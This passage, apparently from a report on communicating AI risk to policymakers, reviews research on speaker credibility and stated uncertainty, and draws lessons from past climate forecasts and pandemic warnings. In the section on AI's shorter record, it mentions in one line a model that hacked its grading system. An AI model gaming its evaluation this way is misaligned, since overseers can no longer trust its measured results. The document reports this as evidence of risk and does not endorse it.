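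In a 2019 paper, Tenney and other colleagues found that speakers who had put their overconfidence into words lost standing when their actual performance came out. Those who had only looked and sounded confident mostly kept their advantage, unless their manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. An honest forecaster who writes down a year therefore takes more risk than a pundit who conveys alarm by tone of voice, because everybody can check the year.

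Critics can now point to the year in the title of *AI 2027* as an error, even though the authors' median forecasts were later. Attacks on a speaker's record are effective. *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (2024) found in an experiment that people who read information discrediting a source considered it much less credible and were less inclined to believe its new claims. Credibility fell somewhat more when the source was a person than when it was a media outlet, especially if the information was about the source's track record. These were sources of misinformation, so an honest forecaster with a mixed record would presumably lose less credibility.

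A witness's mistake may come out the same afternoon, but a forecast about 2035 can stay unrefuted through several elections, and a confident speaker keeps the advantage throughout. Speakers gain credibility from good calibration only if someone checks their predictions. A speaker who wants that credit should include a few predictions that can be checked soon, as *AI 2027* did, and then publish the misses along with the hits.

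### Stating uncertainty

Campaigners sometimes leave out their doubts for fear of sounding weak. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how admitting uncertainty about facts such as unemployment figures affects trust. Adding a numerical range to a figure only slightly lowered people's trust in the figure and its source. Saying in words that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

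An advocate should therefore prefer "between 5% and 20%" to "it could be more or less than 10%". But the ranges in these experiments were narrower than those for AI risk. When one expert gives less than 1% and another gives more than 50%, a listener may decide that nobody knows the answer. We can't tell from these experiments how much the listener would still trust the experts.

### Scientists who ask for policies

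A researcher may be able to explain a risk and then ask for a law without losing credibility, even if asking makes them seem less neutral. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he reported a finding or described risks, and in others he called for action in general or for a particular policy. His credibility was lower only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Calling for limits on carbon emissions from coal plants did not measurably hurt it.

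*Controversy matters* (2017) followed this up with 2,453 American adults and several topics. Recommending a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some conditions and lowered it in one. Much depended on the motives people saw in him, such as whether he wanted to serve the public. Even a plain statement of risk can suggest a motive. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions of scientists' political orientations and credibility* (2018), readers thought a scientist was more conservative when he discussed the risks of marijuana than when he discussed those of flu or severe weather. This raised his credibility among conservatives and lowered it among liberals. The results for climate change were mixed.

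These findings are fairly reassuring about the sample pitch's closing request for independent safety tests, which is closer to asking for an ordinary product rule than for a nuclear power station. A call to stop training large models might hurt the speaker's credibility more. But all three studies measured reactions to a stranger, and a scientist who testifies for the same bill for three years may come to look like a lobbyist.

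### Reporting what experts agree on

An advocate with no credentials can rely on those of experts by reporting what they think. The best evidence on whether this works comes from climate change, where experts have reached a consensus. Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested such messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change substantially corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement (d = 0.47). It barely changed their own beliefs about climate change (d of 0.06 to 0.10) or their worry (d = 0.05), and had no direct effect on support for public action. Some people also read that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, but this had no additional effect.

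So people will accept a correction about what experts believe but barely change their own priorities. Of the four outcomes, the message has a small effect on belief and even less on willingness to act. Messages citing expert opinion also did poorly in a poll that tested messages about AI.

Advocates can make a number more effective by asking people to guess it first. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement on Human-Caused Climate Change* (2015) found that this worked for the level of scientific agreement, and that numbers raised people's estimates of agreement more than words did. Asking for a guess works when people guess too low. The same paper mentions a study of women who guessed, on average, that their risk of breast cancer was 46%, and were relieved to learn that the average risk was 13%. Someone who assumes that AI researchers put the chance of extinction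 at 30% might also be relieved to hear that a typical answer is 5%.

AI risk has no equivalent of the 97% consensus on climate change, because experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. A communicator can honestly say that many leading scientists consider extinction a serious possibility, but a sceptic can then name others who don't, and the argument shifts to which experts are on each side. Narrower claims are safer. For example, far more researchers would agree that nobody can yet guarantee what goals a trained system will have than would agree on any probability of takeover.

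### Rationing strange claims

The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 that members of a group earn "idiosyncrasy credits" by being competent and following its norms. These credits let them later behave in ways the group would not otherwise tolerate. In an experiment he published in 1960, each group of students included a confederate who was unusually good at the group's task. Confederates who followed the group's rules at first and broke them later had more influence than those who broke them from the start.

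People who worry about AI have long shared an informal version of this theory. In 2014 Peter Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, published a post on the forum LessWrong called *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*. He argued that listeners will put up with only so much strangeness from one person, so anyone with several unusual beliefs should choose which to promote and keep quiet about the rest. Someone who wants a senator to consider AI takeover should probably not bring up wild animal suffering in the same meeting. On this view, a speaker who gives the harms-first version of the sample pitch earns a little credit by talking about deepfakes, then uses it to raise the loss of human control.

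Hollander's theory only partly supports this advice. His confederates earned their credit by being right in front of the group over many rounds, and two sentences about deepfakes show very little competence. Helping a legislator's office with several ordinary AI bills first would be a better way to earn credit. A speaker can also end up with more credit than before if a strange claim turns out to be correct. Hinton and Bengio's public support in 2023 did something like this for people who had warned about AI when hardly anyone took the idea seriously.

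Evidence also suggests that steady dissent has some influence even when the dissenters have no credit with the group. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and colleagues put two confederates in groups of six who were judging the colour of blue slides. The other members said "green" about 8% of the time when the confederates called every slide green, but only about 1% of the time when the confederates were inconsistent. An advocate who talks only about deepfakes in the spring and about extinction in the autumn may seem inconsistent in the same way, and the legislator will want to know which risk the advocate believed in all along.

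## Climate change: alarming scenarios, deadlines and trust in scientists

Climate scientists have warned lawmakers about a disputed future danger since the 1980s, so many of their forecasts are old enough to check. The most famous warning came on 23 June 1988, when the NASA climate scientist James Hansen testified before a US Senate committee during a severe drought and heat wave.

### Hansen's three scenarios

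Hansen began *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988) with measurements. The world was almost 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average, and the probability of so much warming by chance was about 1%. He then showed a graph with three possible futures. Scenario A had rapid growth in greenhouse gases and no large volcanic eruptions, which cool the planet. Scenario B had moderate growth and a few eruptions. In scenario C, greenhouse gases stopped increasing after 2000. All his maps of future temperatures were for scenario B.

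Hansen also told the senators that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect, and the Associated Press (1988) put this in the first sentence of its report. According to House testimony from the following year that the National Academies reprinted, many people still thought he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. The hot weather at the time probably influenced them more than his caveat did.

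In July 1998 Patrick Michaels, of the free-market Cato Institute, told a House committee that Hansen's forecast had been "an astounding failure". His testimony (Cato Institute, 1998) compared the warming predicted by scenario A between 1988 and 1997, 0.45°C, with the measured warming of 0.11°C. Hansen later complained that Michaels had erased scenarios B and C from the graph in public presentations, and Grist reports that Michaels also left them out of his testimony. The novelist Michael Crichton then wrote that Hansen had been wrong by 300%, and Hansen heard that a US senator was treating Crichton's words as science.

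In Michaels's defence, Hansen had called scenario A "business as usual" in front of the senators, as Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, concedes. Hansen's scientific paper, though, called B "perhaps the most plausible" of the three, and A was a poor match for what had happened by 1998. Mount Pinatubo had erupted in 1991, and governments had agreed to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer and are also greenhouse gases. Most of the early difference between A and B came from gases other than carbon dioxide.

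### Checking the models

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with later temperatures. Ten were consistent with what happened, four were too warm and three were too cool.

A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because people emit more or less than its authors assumed. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues divided each temperature change, ΔT, by the change in forcing, ΔF, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system. They then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing in watts per square metre from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

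implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF.

By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Hansen's scenarios scored as follows:

| Scenario | Skill on temperature | Skill after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
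| B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Hansen's Scenario B overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%, partly because its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing. For a given amount of forcing, the model produced roughly a fifth too much warming (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. In 2005, Hansen called B "almost dead on the money", but admitted that the close agreement was partly luck because the model was too sensitive to carbon dioxide.

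Scenario C came closest to the real temperatures even though greenhouse gases kept increasing after 2000. Its low forcing probably offset the model's high sensitivity. An AI forecast could also get the right year for the wrong reasons, for example if it overestimated both how fast companies would buy computing power and how hard it would be to automate research.

Because Hansen had published three scenarios, he could point to the other two when a critic showed only one, and later researchers could work out which assumptions had failed. He would have been easier to defend if he had also described the scenarios in the same words in the Senate as in the paper, and said each time which one he expected.

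The two endings of *AI 2027* are not comparable to Hansen's scenarios, because they share the same timeline until late 2027. A version in which AI takes another decade to automate research would be more comparable. *AI 2027* could also list its assumptions about spending and computing power separately from its assumptions about what AI systems do with that computing power. If investors lost interest and progress stalled, the dates would be wrong, but this would provide little evidence about whether training produces unintended goals.

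### Too little drama or too much

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists understate their findings more often than they exaggerate them, though critics often accuse them of exaggerating. The researchers call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it to scientists demanding more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones.

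Sea level is one example. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, projected a rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the actual rise between 1993 and 2006 was 3.3 mm a year. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. That range left out future changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets, because the IPCC had no reliable model of how the flow might speed up. Soon afterwards, individual scientists' estimates went as high as two metres.

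Brysse and colleagues also describe a case in which scientists were criticized for sounding an alarm. In January 1992 NASA researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no similar attack on scientists for being too cautious.

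The evidence for a general bias is weaker. Several of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite cover the same data, and Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic over- or underestimation of temperature. Scientists seem most likely to understate a danger when they can't model it and leave it out, as with the ice sheets. Loss of control over AI is hard to model, so a cautious panel of AI experts might leave it out of its estimates too. Readers could then conclude that the risk is negligible. The organisers of the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk worried about a similar reticence.

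The opposite worry is that people present the worst case as the expected one. Climate researchers have mostly argued about this in relation to RCP8.5, a pathway in which emissions keep growing for most of the century. Hausfather and colleagues describe it as a high-emissions extreme, like Hansen's scenario A, but many papers and news stories called it "business as usual". The same phrase had already caused trouble in 1988. In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that following this pathway would take a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They expected about 3°C of warming by then under existing policies, rather than the almost 5°C in RCP8.5.

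Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway, and that the pathway was still useful for planning up to 2050. Both sides could be right, since the coal boom that Hausfather and Peters found implausible comes mostly later in the century. Someone designing a sea wall also has good reason to study an unlikely extreme, but calling that extreme the default is a problem.

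*The Uninhabitable Earth*, an essay by the journalist David Wallace-Wells in *New York* magazine in July 2017, described deadly heat, famine and economic collapse. He wrote that these were not predictions, but also that they showed where the planet was heading without aggressive action, which many readers would take as a prediction. He blamed public complacency partly on scientists' reticence.

Many of the scientists were unimpressed. The climatologist Michael Mann, who does not play down climate change himself, said the essay exaggerated the near-term danger of methane from thawing permafrost. He also pointed out a mistake about satellite data, which the magazine corrected. Reviewers for Climate Feedback, a site where scientists assess news stories, rated the essay's credibility low. It was nevertheless the most-read article the magazine had ever published. The magazine's best response to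 the criticism was to publish an annotated version with a source for each claim, so that critics could dispute particular sentences. An AI takeover story could also attract a huge audience and irritate experts.

### A disaster film and its viewers

In the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming disrupts ocean currents and plunges the northern hemisphere into an ice age within days, which is physically impossible. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 American adults a few weeks after its release. Among the 139 who had seen it, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Viewers also thought flooded cities and a new ice age more likely than non-viewers did, and more of them intended to do something about climate change.

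People who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film. The differences remained when Leiserowitz controlled for political views and demographics, but such adjustments never account for every factor. Only about a tenth of American adults saw the film in cinemas, so it could not have changed national opinion much.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) questioned British viewers before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*. The viewers became more concerned about climate change but less likely to believe it would cause extreme events. They also had trouble telling the science from the fiction. A film about an AI takeover could have the same mixed effect, making people more anxious about AI while leading them to associate losing control of it with Hollywood. A survey that measured only concern would miss the second effect.

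### Do dire messages backfire?

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer suggested that frightening messages make some people deny climate change because they threaten the belief that the world is just and orderly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes their first experiment, in which 97 Berkeley undergraduates read an article that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical after the terrible ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one.

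Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that in the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that described the world as either just or unjust. Everyone then saw the same alarming videos, and those who had unscrambled the just-world sentences were more sceptical about climate change.

This work, which campaigners have often cited as proof that gloomy messages backfire, is based on only 142 people. An experiment that splits 45 people into two groups can reliably detect only large effects (a d of about 0.8 or more), and messages rarely have effects that large. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Feinberg and Willer, with two colleagues, called their original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people.

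In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first ran five replications of three highly cited climate messaging strategies, with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuade people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

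### Eleven messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test of gloomy messages. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a literary passage unrelated to climate. One exercise used "doom and gloom" to make people feel bad about the consequences of climate change. Others described scientific agreement, made the problem feel closer to home or had people write a letter for a child to read in the future.

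Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. They could then complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, and the researchers paid for one real tree per completed page.

The gloom exercise increased sharing the most, by 12.1 percentage points. The exercise that made climate change feel closer increased belief the most, by 2.3 points, and the letter increased policy support the most, by 2.6. No exercise increased the number of trees, and four seemed to reduce it, including gloom and the letter.

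Gloomy messages also seemed to reduce policy support among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change. This is the best evidence that alarming messages can backfire on sceptics, and it comes from a far larger sample than Feinberg and Willer's, although they measured scepticism rather than policy support.

The tree result is harder to interpret. The exercises that seemed to reduce planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience with the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five other exercises now had positive effects. About half of the comparison group had also completed all eight pages, so they could not have done more. The study therefore gives good evidence that gloom makes people willing to pass on a message, but only weak evidence that it discourages effort.

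Sharing a post takes almost no effort, so a campaigner who counts shares could easily overestimate how many people will phone a legislator. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), by Vlasceanu and another team, directly tested how 17 messages affected advocacy among 31,324 US residents. Hopeful messages did well, according to the headline of The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). This fits the research on fear appeals, which work better when people also hear that they can do something useful.

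### Twelve years to save the world

In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. In the scenarios that achieved this with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. *The Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In January 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the world ending in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said only someone with the social intelligence of a sea sponge would take this literally.

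The IPCC had stated what it would take to meet a target. In the headline, this became a time limit for avoiding catastrophe, and Ocasio-Cortez's version sounded like the date of the catastrophe itself. The report estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the existing rate, and that the damage would get worse with further warming. It did not predict a sudden catastrophe in 2030. Myles Allen, one of its lead authors, publicly asked protesters to stop saying that something globally terrible would happen that year.

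The 2030 deadline has not passed, so nobody can yet measure how passing it affects trust. For earlier deadlines, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had already passed. They worried that failed predictions would make people ignore later warnings, but they did not measure trust.

The 1992 ozone warning is closer to direct evidence, since it gave a date and publicly failed. It brought hostile editorials and made NASA more cautious, but these reactions from newspapers and officials don't show what the public thought. By contrast, participants in the 63-country study rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100 on average, after decades of failed predictions. But belief in climate change is not the same as trust in the people who warn about it, and both might have been higher without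 the failures.

The climate evidence doesn't establish that missed deadlines damage trust, but it is plausible that they do, especially given the experiments in which confident speakers lost credibility after a mistake. The loss of trust may also be limited to whoever made the failed prediction. A senator who remembers that one group predicted disaster by a certain year may stop inviting that group but still listen to the IPCC.

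### A shorter record for AI

Hansen could begin with a century of thermometer readings. People warning about AI can begin with measurements of what AI systems can do, or with incidents such as the model that hacked its grading system, but they have no record of takeovers to extrapolate from. Hausfather and colleagues left one projection out of their main analysis because ten years of data was too little to judge it. Researchers will never be able to check takeover stories against a long record, because a permanent loss of control could happen only once.

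Climate scientists also know a good deal about how forcing produces warming. AI forecasters can compare predicted spending and abilities with what actually happened, but there is no accepted formula for converting either into a probability that people lose control of AI. Publishing several scenarios would make their assumptions easier to examine, but it would not close this gap.

If the world misses a climate target, it can still aim to limit further warming, because 1.6°C is better than 2°C. But if advocates say that humanity will lose control of AI by a certain year and that year passes without it happening, they look wrong even if it happens later.

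Messages about AI risk may change beliefs more than messages about climate change do, because fewer people have made up their minds about AI. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues found that consensus messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them. But the sceptics in the climate experiments were mostly members of the public who doubted what most specialists accept, whereas some sceptics about AI takeover are specialists. An experiment in which gloomy messages put off doubtful survey participants is therefore a poor guide to how a machine learning professor would react.

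The safest lesson for the sample pitch is to tie the deadline to a condition instead of a date, as the IPCC's actual statement did. The speaker could ask Congress to require tests before companies let AI systems run their own research, instead of before 2028. That deadline wouldn't expire when a year ends, but the speaker would still have to define the condition clearly enough that a company couldn't spend years arguing that it hadn't reached that point.

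## Pandemic preparedness: a novel, exercises and false alarms

Climate warnings reached lawmakers through decades of reports and news coverage, so it is hard to trace a decision to any one warning. Pandemic preparedness has a better-documented case, in which a US president read a thriller about a biological attack and within a year signed a budget for protecting civilians from such attacks.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

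In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in autumn 1997, a mad scientist infects New York with a cross between smallpox and an insect virus that destroys nerves. Preston had help from people who already took biological terrorism seriously. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) names three of them: Richard Danzig, who had been under secretary of the Navy; Frank Young, a federal emergency health official; and Bill Patrick, who had made germ weapons for the United States. The novel therefore exposed the president to some of the worries already held within his own government.

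Bill Clinton heard about the book in December 1997 from the geneticist Craig Venter. He read it and asked officials and members of Congress what they thought. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, answered that the scenario was "theoretically plausible".

In March 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House aide in charge of counterterrorism, ran an exercise for about 40 senior officials, including Cabinet members. A genetic engineer had invented another hybrid virus for the exercise. The officials soon discovered that the government had little idea how to identify such a virus or whether to quarantine people, but nobody discussed whether terrorists could make one.

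On 10 April Clinton and his Cabinet met seven outside experts and asked them whether the fears were plausible. The experts said yes. Their answer is unsurprising because Clarke had chosen them with advice from Venter, Young and the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg, who were all in the group. Young then suggested spending about $100 million a year on civilian defences. Lederberg wanted at least five times as much, and the group proposed almost $2 billion over five years.

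In June Clinton asked Congress for about $300 million for defenses against biological and chemical terrorism. In October he signed a budget with about $51 million for a civilian stockpile of drugs and vaccines, as TIME recounts. The following year he asked for $1.4 billion to defend against chemical and biological attacks, according to Russo in *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*.

### How much the novel explains

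People soon began to say that Clinton had made policy because of a thriller. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the spending an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction. TIME quotes a scholar who wrote that the April meeting took place "as a result of" Clinton's reading.

Clinton did say the book had impressed him. In Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), he says Preston's sources seemed fairly credible and that novelists who imagine the future are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. But he also lists the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the Oklahoma City bombing and the size of the Soviet weapons programmes. He adds that his national security adviser had just teased him for raising the subject six years earlier, when nobody else was thinking about it.

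That last point deserves some caution, because politicians like to say they saw a problem early. Clinton's memoir also suggests that he was worried before he read the novel. In the passage Wright quotes, Clinton asks Venter whether terrorists could combine smallpox with another deadly virus, and Venter then recommends the novel. But Clinton published the memoir in 2004, and the novel's plot may have colored his memory of the conversation.

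There were many other influences. In November 1997 the defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that that much anthrax would kill half of Washington. In February 1998 Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ weapons programme, described it publicly for the first time. Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors, and two Pentagon panels had just called for more spending.

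The novel probably brought the April meeting forward and gave officials an example they all knew. It is much less likely to have determined the amount of money, which the experts argued about among themselves. Research on absorbing stories predicts that Clinton would have raised few objections while reading, but he did ask other people to check the plot. His choice of people weakened that check. Sceptical terrorism analysts, including some in his own government, thought terrorists would keep using bombs, but none of the seven experts at the table was there to argue that.

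### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former officials met at Andrews Air Force Base for a smallpox exercise called Dark Winter. Former Senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, played himself. The players held three mock National Security Council meetings, covering about two weeks of the scenario, and watched video news clips between decisions. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002), by the end of the exercise smallpox had infected 16,000 people in 25 states and had reached 15 other countries. The United States had about 12 million doses of vaccine.

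In the smallpox exercise *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), the designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, but the players heard that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 people. That figure is on a slide in the script, though an earlier slide explains that smallpox usually spreads through close contact and that isolation and vaccination can prevent this.

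Many specialists objected. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, Michael Lane, who had directed the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), says a patient rarely infected more than two or three others. Patients became infectious only once they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to leave bed. Lane also thought it totally unrealistic to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

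The difference compounds quickly. If nobody intervenes, one case leads to 10⁴ = 10,000 new cases in the fourth round of infections when each case infects ten people, compared with 3⁴ = 81 when each infects three. Even a small change in the rate matters. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, Meltzer and colleagues (2001) started with 100 infected people and a programme of quarantine and vaccination. They expected about 4,200 cases and 9.1 million doses at a rate of three, and about 1,550 cases and 3.3 million doses at a rate of two, even though the response began 15 days later in the second scenario.

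A rate of ten was extreme but within the range of earlier estimates. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites estimates from 4.5 to 10.1, while *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treats two to five as plausible for historic smallpox. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The high estimates describe spread among people with no immunity before anyone responds, whereas Lane was describing real outbreaks, in which many people had been vaccinated and health workers were isolating patients.

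Dark Winter's designers drew heavily on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, but Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972*, points out that they omitted its social conditions. The disease had spread mainly among marginalized Kosovo Albanians, who had little access to public health services. Someone who knew this might have concluded that ordinary clinics in poor areas were the best defence, but the exercise was about managing an attack.

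The players' most useful discoveries were that hospitals had no spare capacity and that federal and state officials disagreed about who was responsible for what. Neither discovery depended on the rate of ten. For Atlantic Storm, another smallpox exercise a few years later, the designers chose a rate of no more than three. One of them explains in Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* that they wanted estimates public health officials would accept, and that the problem was big enough with conservative ones. The designer of a takeover story could make the same choice, for example by giving the AI system ordinary hacking skills instead of a miracle weapon.

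### The smallpox vaccination campaign

The attacks of 11 September 2001 followed, and that autumn letters containing anthrax killed five people. In December 2002, with war against Iraq approaching, President George W. Bush announced a national smallpox vaccination campaign. Dark Winter was one of several influences on that decision. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had referred to it a number of times, but the real attacks surely mattered more.

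The government planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, followed by up to 10 million other health and emergency workers. Ten weeks after the start, about 6% of the first group had been vaccinated, according to *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In total, fewer than 40,000 people were vaccinated.

The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* attributes much of this to the government's failure to explain itself. Health workers knew the vaccine had risks, and Bush had said several times that he had no information that an attack was imminent. Nobody told them why vaccination was still urgent. The target also had a weak basis. The government's vaccine advisers first recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. They raised the number to 500,000 after news reports that the White House was considering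 that figure, using what their chairman called a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation of about 100 workers at each of 5,100 hospitals.

In surveys in 2002, most health workers had supported a limited smallpox vaccination campaign and said they would take part. A frightening scenario may have helped to persuade leaders, but nurses and doctors wanted evidence before they accepted a personal risk. Lane, one of the campaign's best-informed critics, had wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 first responders, which is roughly the number of people the campaign vaccinated.

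### Whether a scenario steers spending

The smallpox campaign took resources from other public health work. In a survey of local health agencies in March 2003, 79% said it had hurt their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some had also delayed childhood vaccinations or cancelled family planning clinics.

Paul Pillar, deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center in the late 1990s, made a similar complaint about the Clinton years. He said emergency exercises always featured a chemical or biological attack, never a conventional one, and that the focus on worst cases "skewed priorities and misdirected resources". In August 1998, two months after Clinton's budget request, al-Qaeda killed 224 people at two American embassies with truck bombs, and in 2001 it attacked with hijacked planes.

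The 1998 request also included $43 million for the CDC to improve disease detection and communication, which would help in any epidemic. The novel was about a fictional virus, but the stockpile it helped to get funded was used in other emergencies. It provided supplies to New York on 11 September 2001 and antibiotics after the anthrax letters.

The stockpile did narrow over time, though. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that for much of the previous decade, nearly half of the stockpile's budget had gone to anthrax vaccine. Officials had never fully replaced the tens of millions of masks distributed from it during the 2009 flu pandemic. The vaccine's manufacturer had lobbied hard, so frightening scenarios are only part of the explanation. A scenario seems most likely to distort spending when somebody already has a product to sell for the specific threat it describes.

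### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 an unfamiliar flu virus killed a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and made at least a dozen others ill. Tests suggested that as many as 500 people had been infected. The virus resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans, and almost nobody under 50 had immunity to it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the health secretary, reconstructed what happened next.

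On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers met in Atlanta. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these numbers, and they had no evidence that the virus was as deadly as its 1918 ancestor. CDC director David Sencer then wrote a memo that called a widespread outbreak a "strong possibility" and mentioned the deaths of 1918 in its second point. The modest chance had become a forecast with a death toll by 15 March, when health secretary David Mathews told the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews also gave President Gerald Ford a new history of the 1918 pandemic.

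Sencer's recollection was different. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) insist that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. The memo supports Neustadt and Fineberg's account more than Sencer and Millar's, although Mathews exaggerated far beyond what the memo contained.

A vaccination programme could be sensible even at low odds. If there was a 10% chance of a pandemic and a 5% chance that it would be as deadly as 1918, the chance of a million deaths would be 0.5%. That is an average of 5,000 deaths, and the programme cost only about $137 million. The mistake was to treat manufacturing the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stockpile the vaccine instead of preparing to immunize everybody, and nobody answered.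 Sencer's staff had a serious reason to reject stockpiling, since the vaccine took two weeks to work and flu could cross the country by plane in less, but they never said what evidence would change their minds.

The government vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks, but no pandemic came. Doctors then found an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disorder, among those vaccinated, and officials stopped the programme in December. The next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

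The effect on public trust is uncertain. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting damage to public confidence and to people's willingness to seek vaccines. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, but said nobody had good information. They were much surer that doctors, journalists and members of Congress overwhelmingly remembered the programme as a fiasco. People warning about AI most need to reach these groups, and a survey of the general public would largely miss them.

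### Swine flu in 2009

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of another swine flu virus, H1N1. Governments bought vaccine for much of their populations, but most people who caught the virus were only mildly ill. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, accused the WHO and governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It also criticized the WHO for not disclosing the names and interests of its emergency advisers, some of whom had links to drug companies.

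The declaration was only partly a false alarm. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that whether a disease is pandemic depends on how far it has spread, not how deadly it is. By that definition the declaration was correct, and researchers later estimated that the virus had killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. But most people hear "pandemic" and think of 1918. A WHO web page had encouraged this by describing pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. WHO removed the phrase shortly before the declaration, and critics took the removal as evidence that it had made a pandemic easier to declare.

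Harvey Fineberg, who had investigated the 1976 programme, chaired the WHO's own review. In 2011 his committee reported no evidence of wrongdoing, but said the WHO should have measured severity as well as spread and should not have kept its advisers' names secret.

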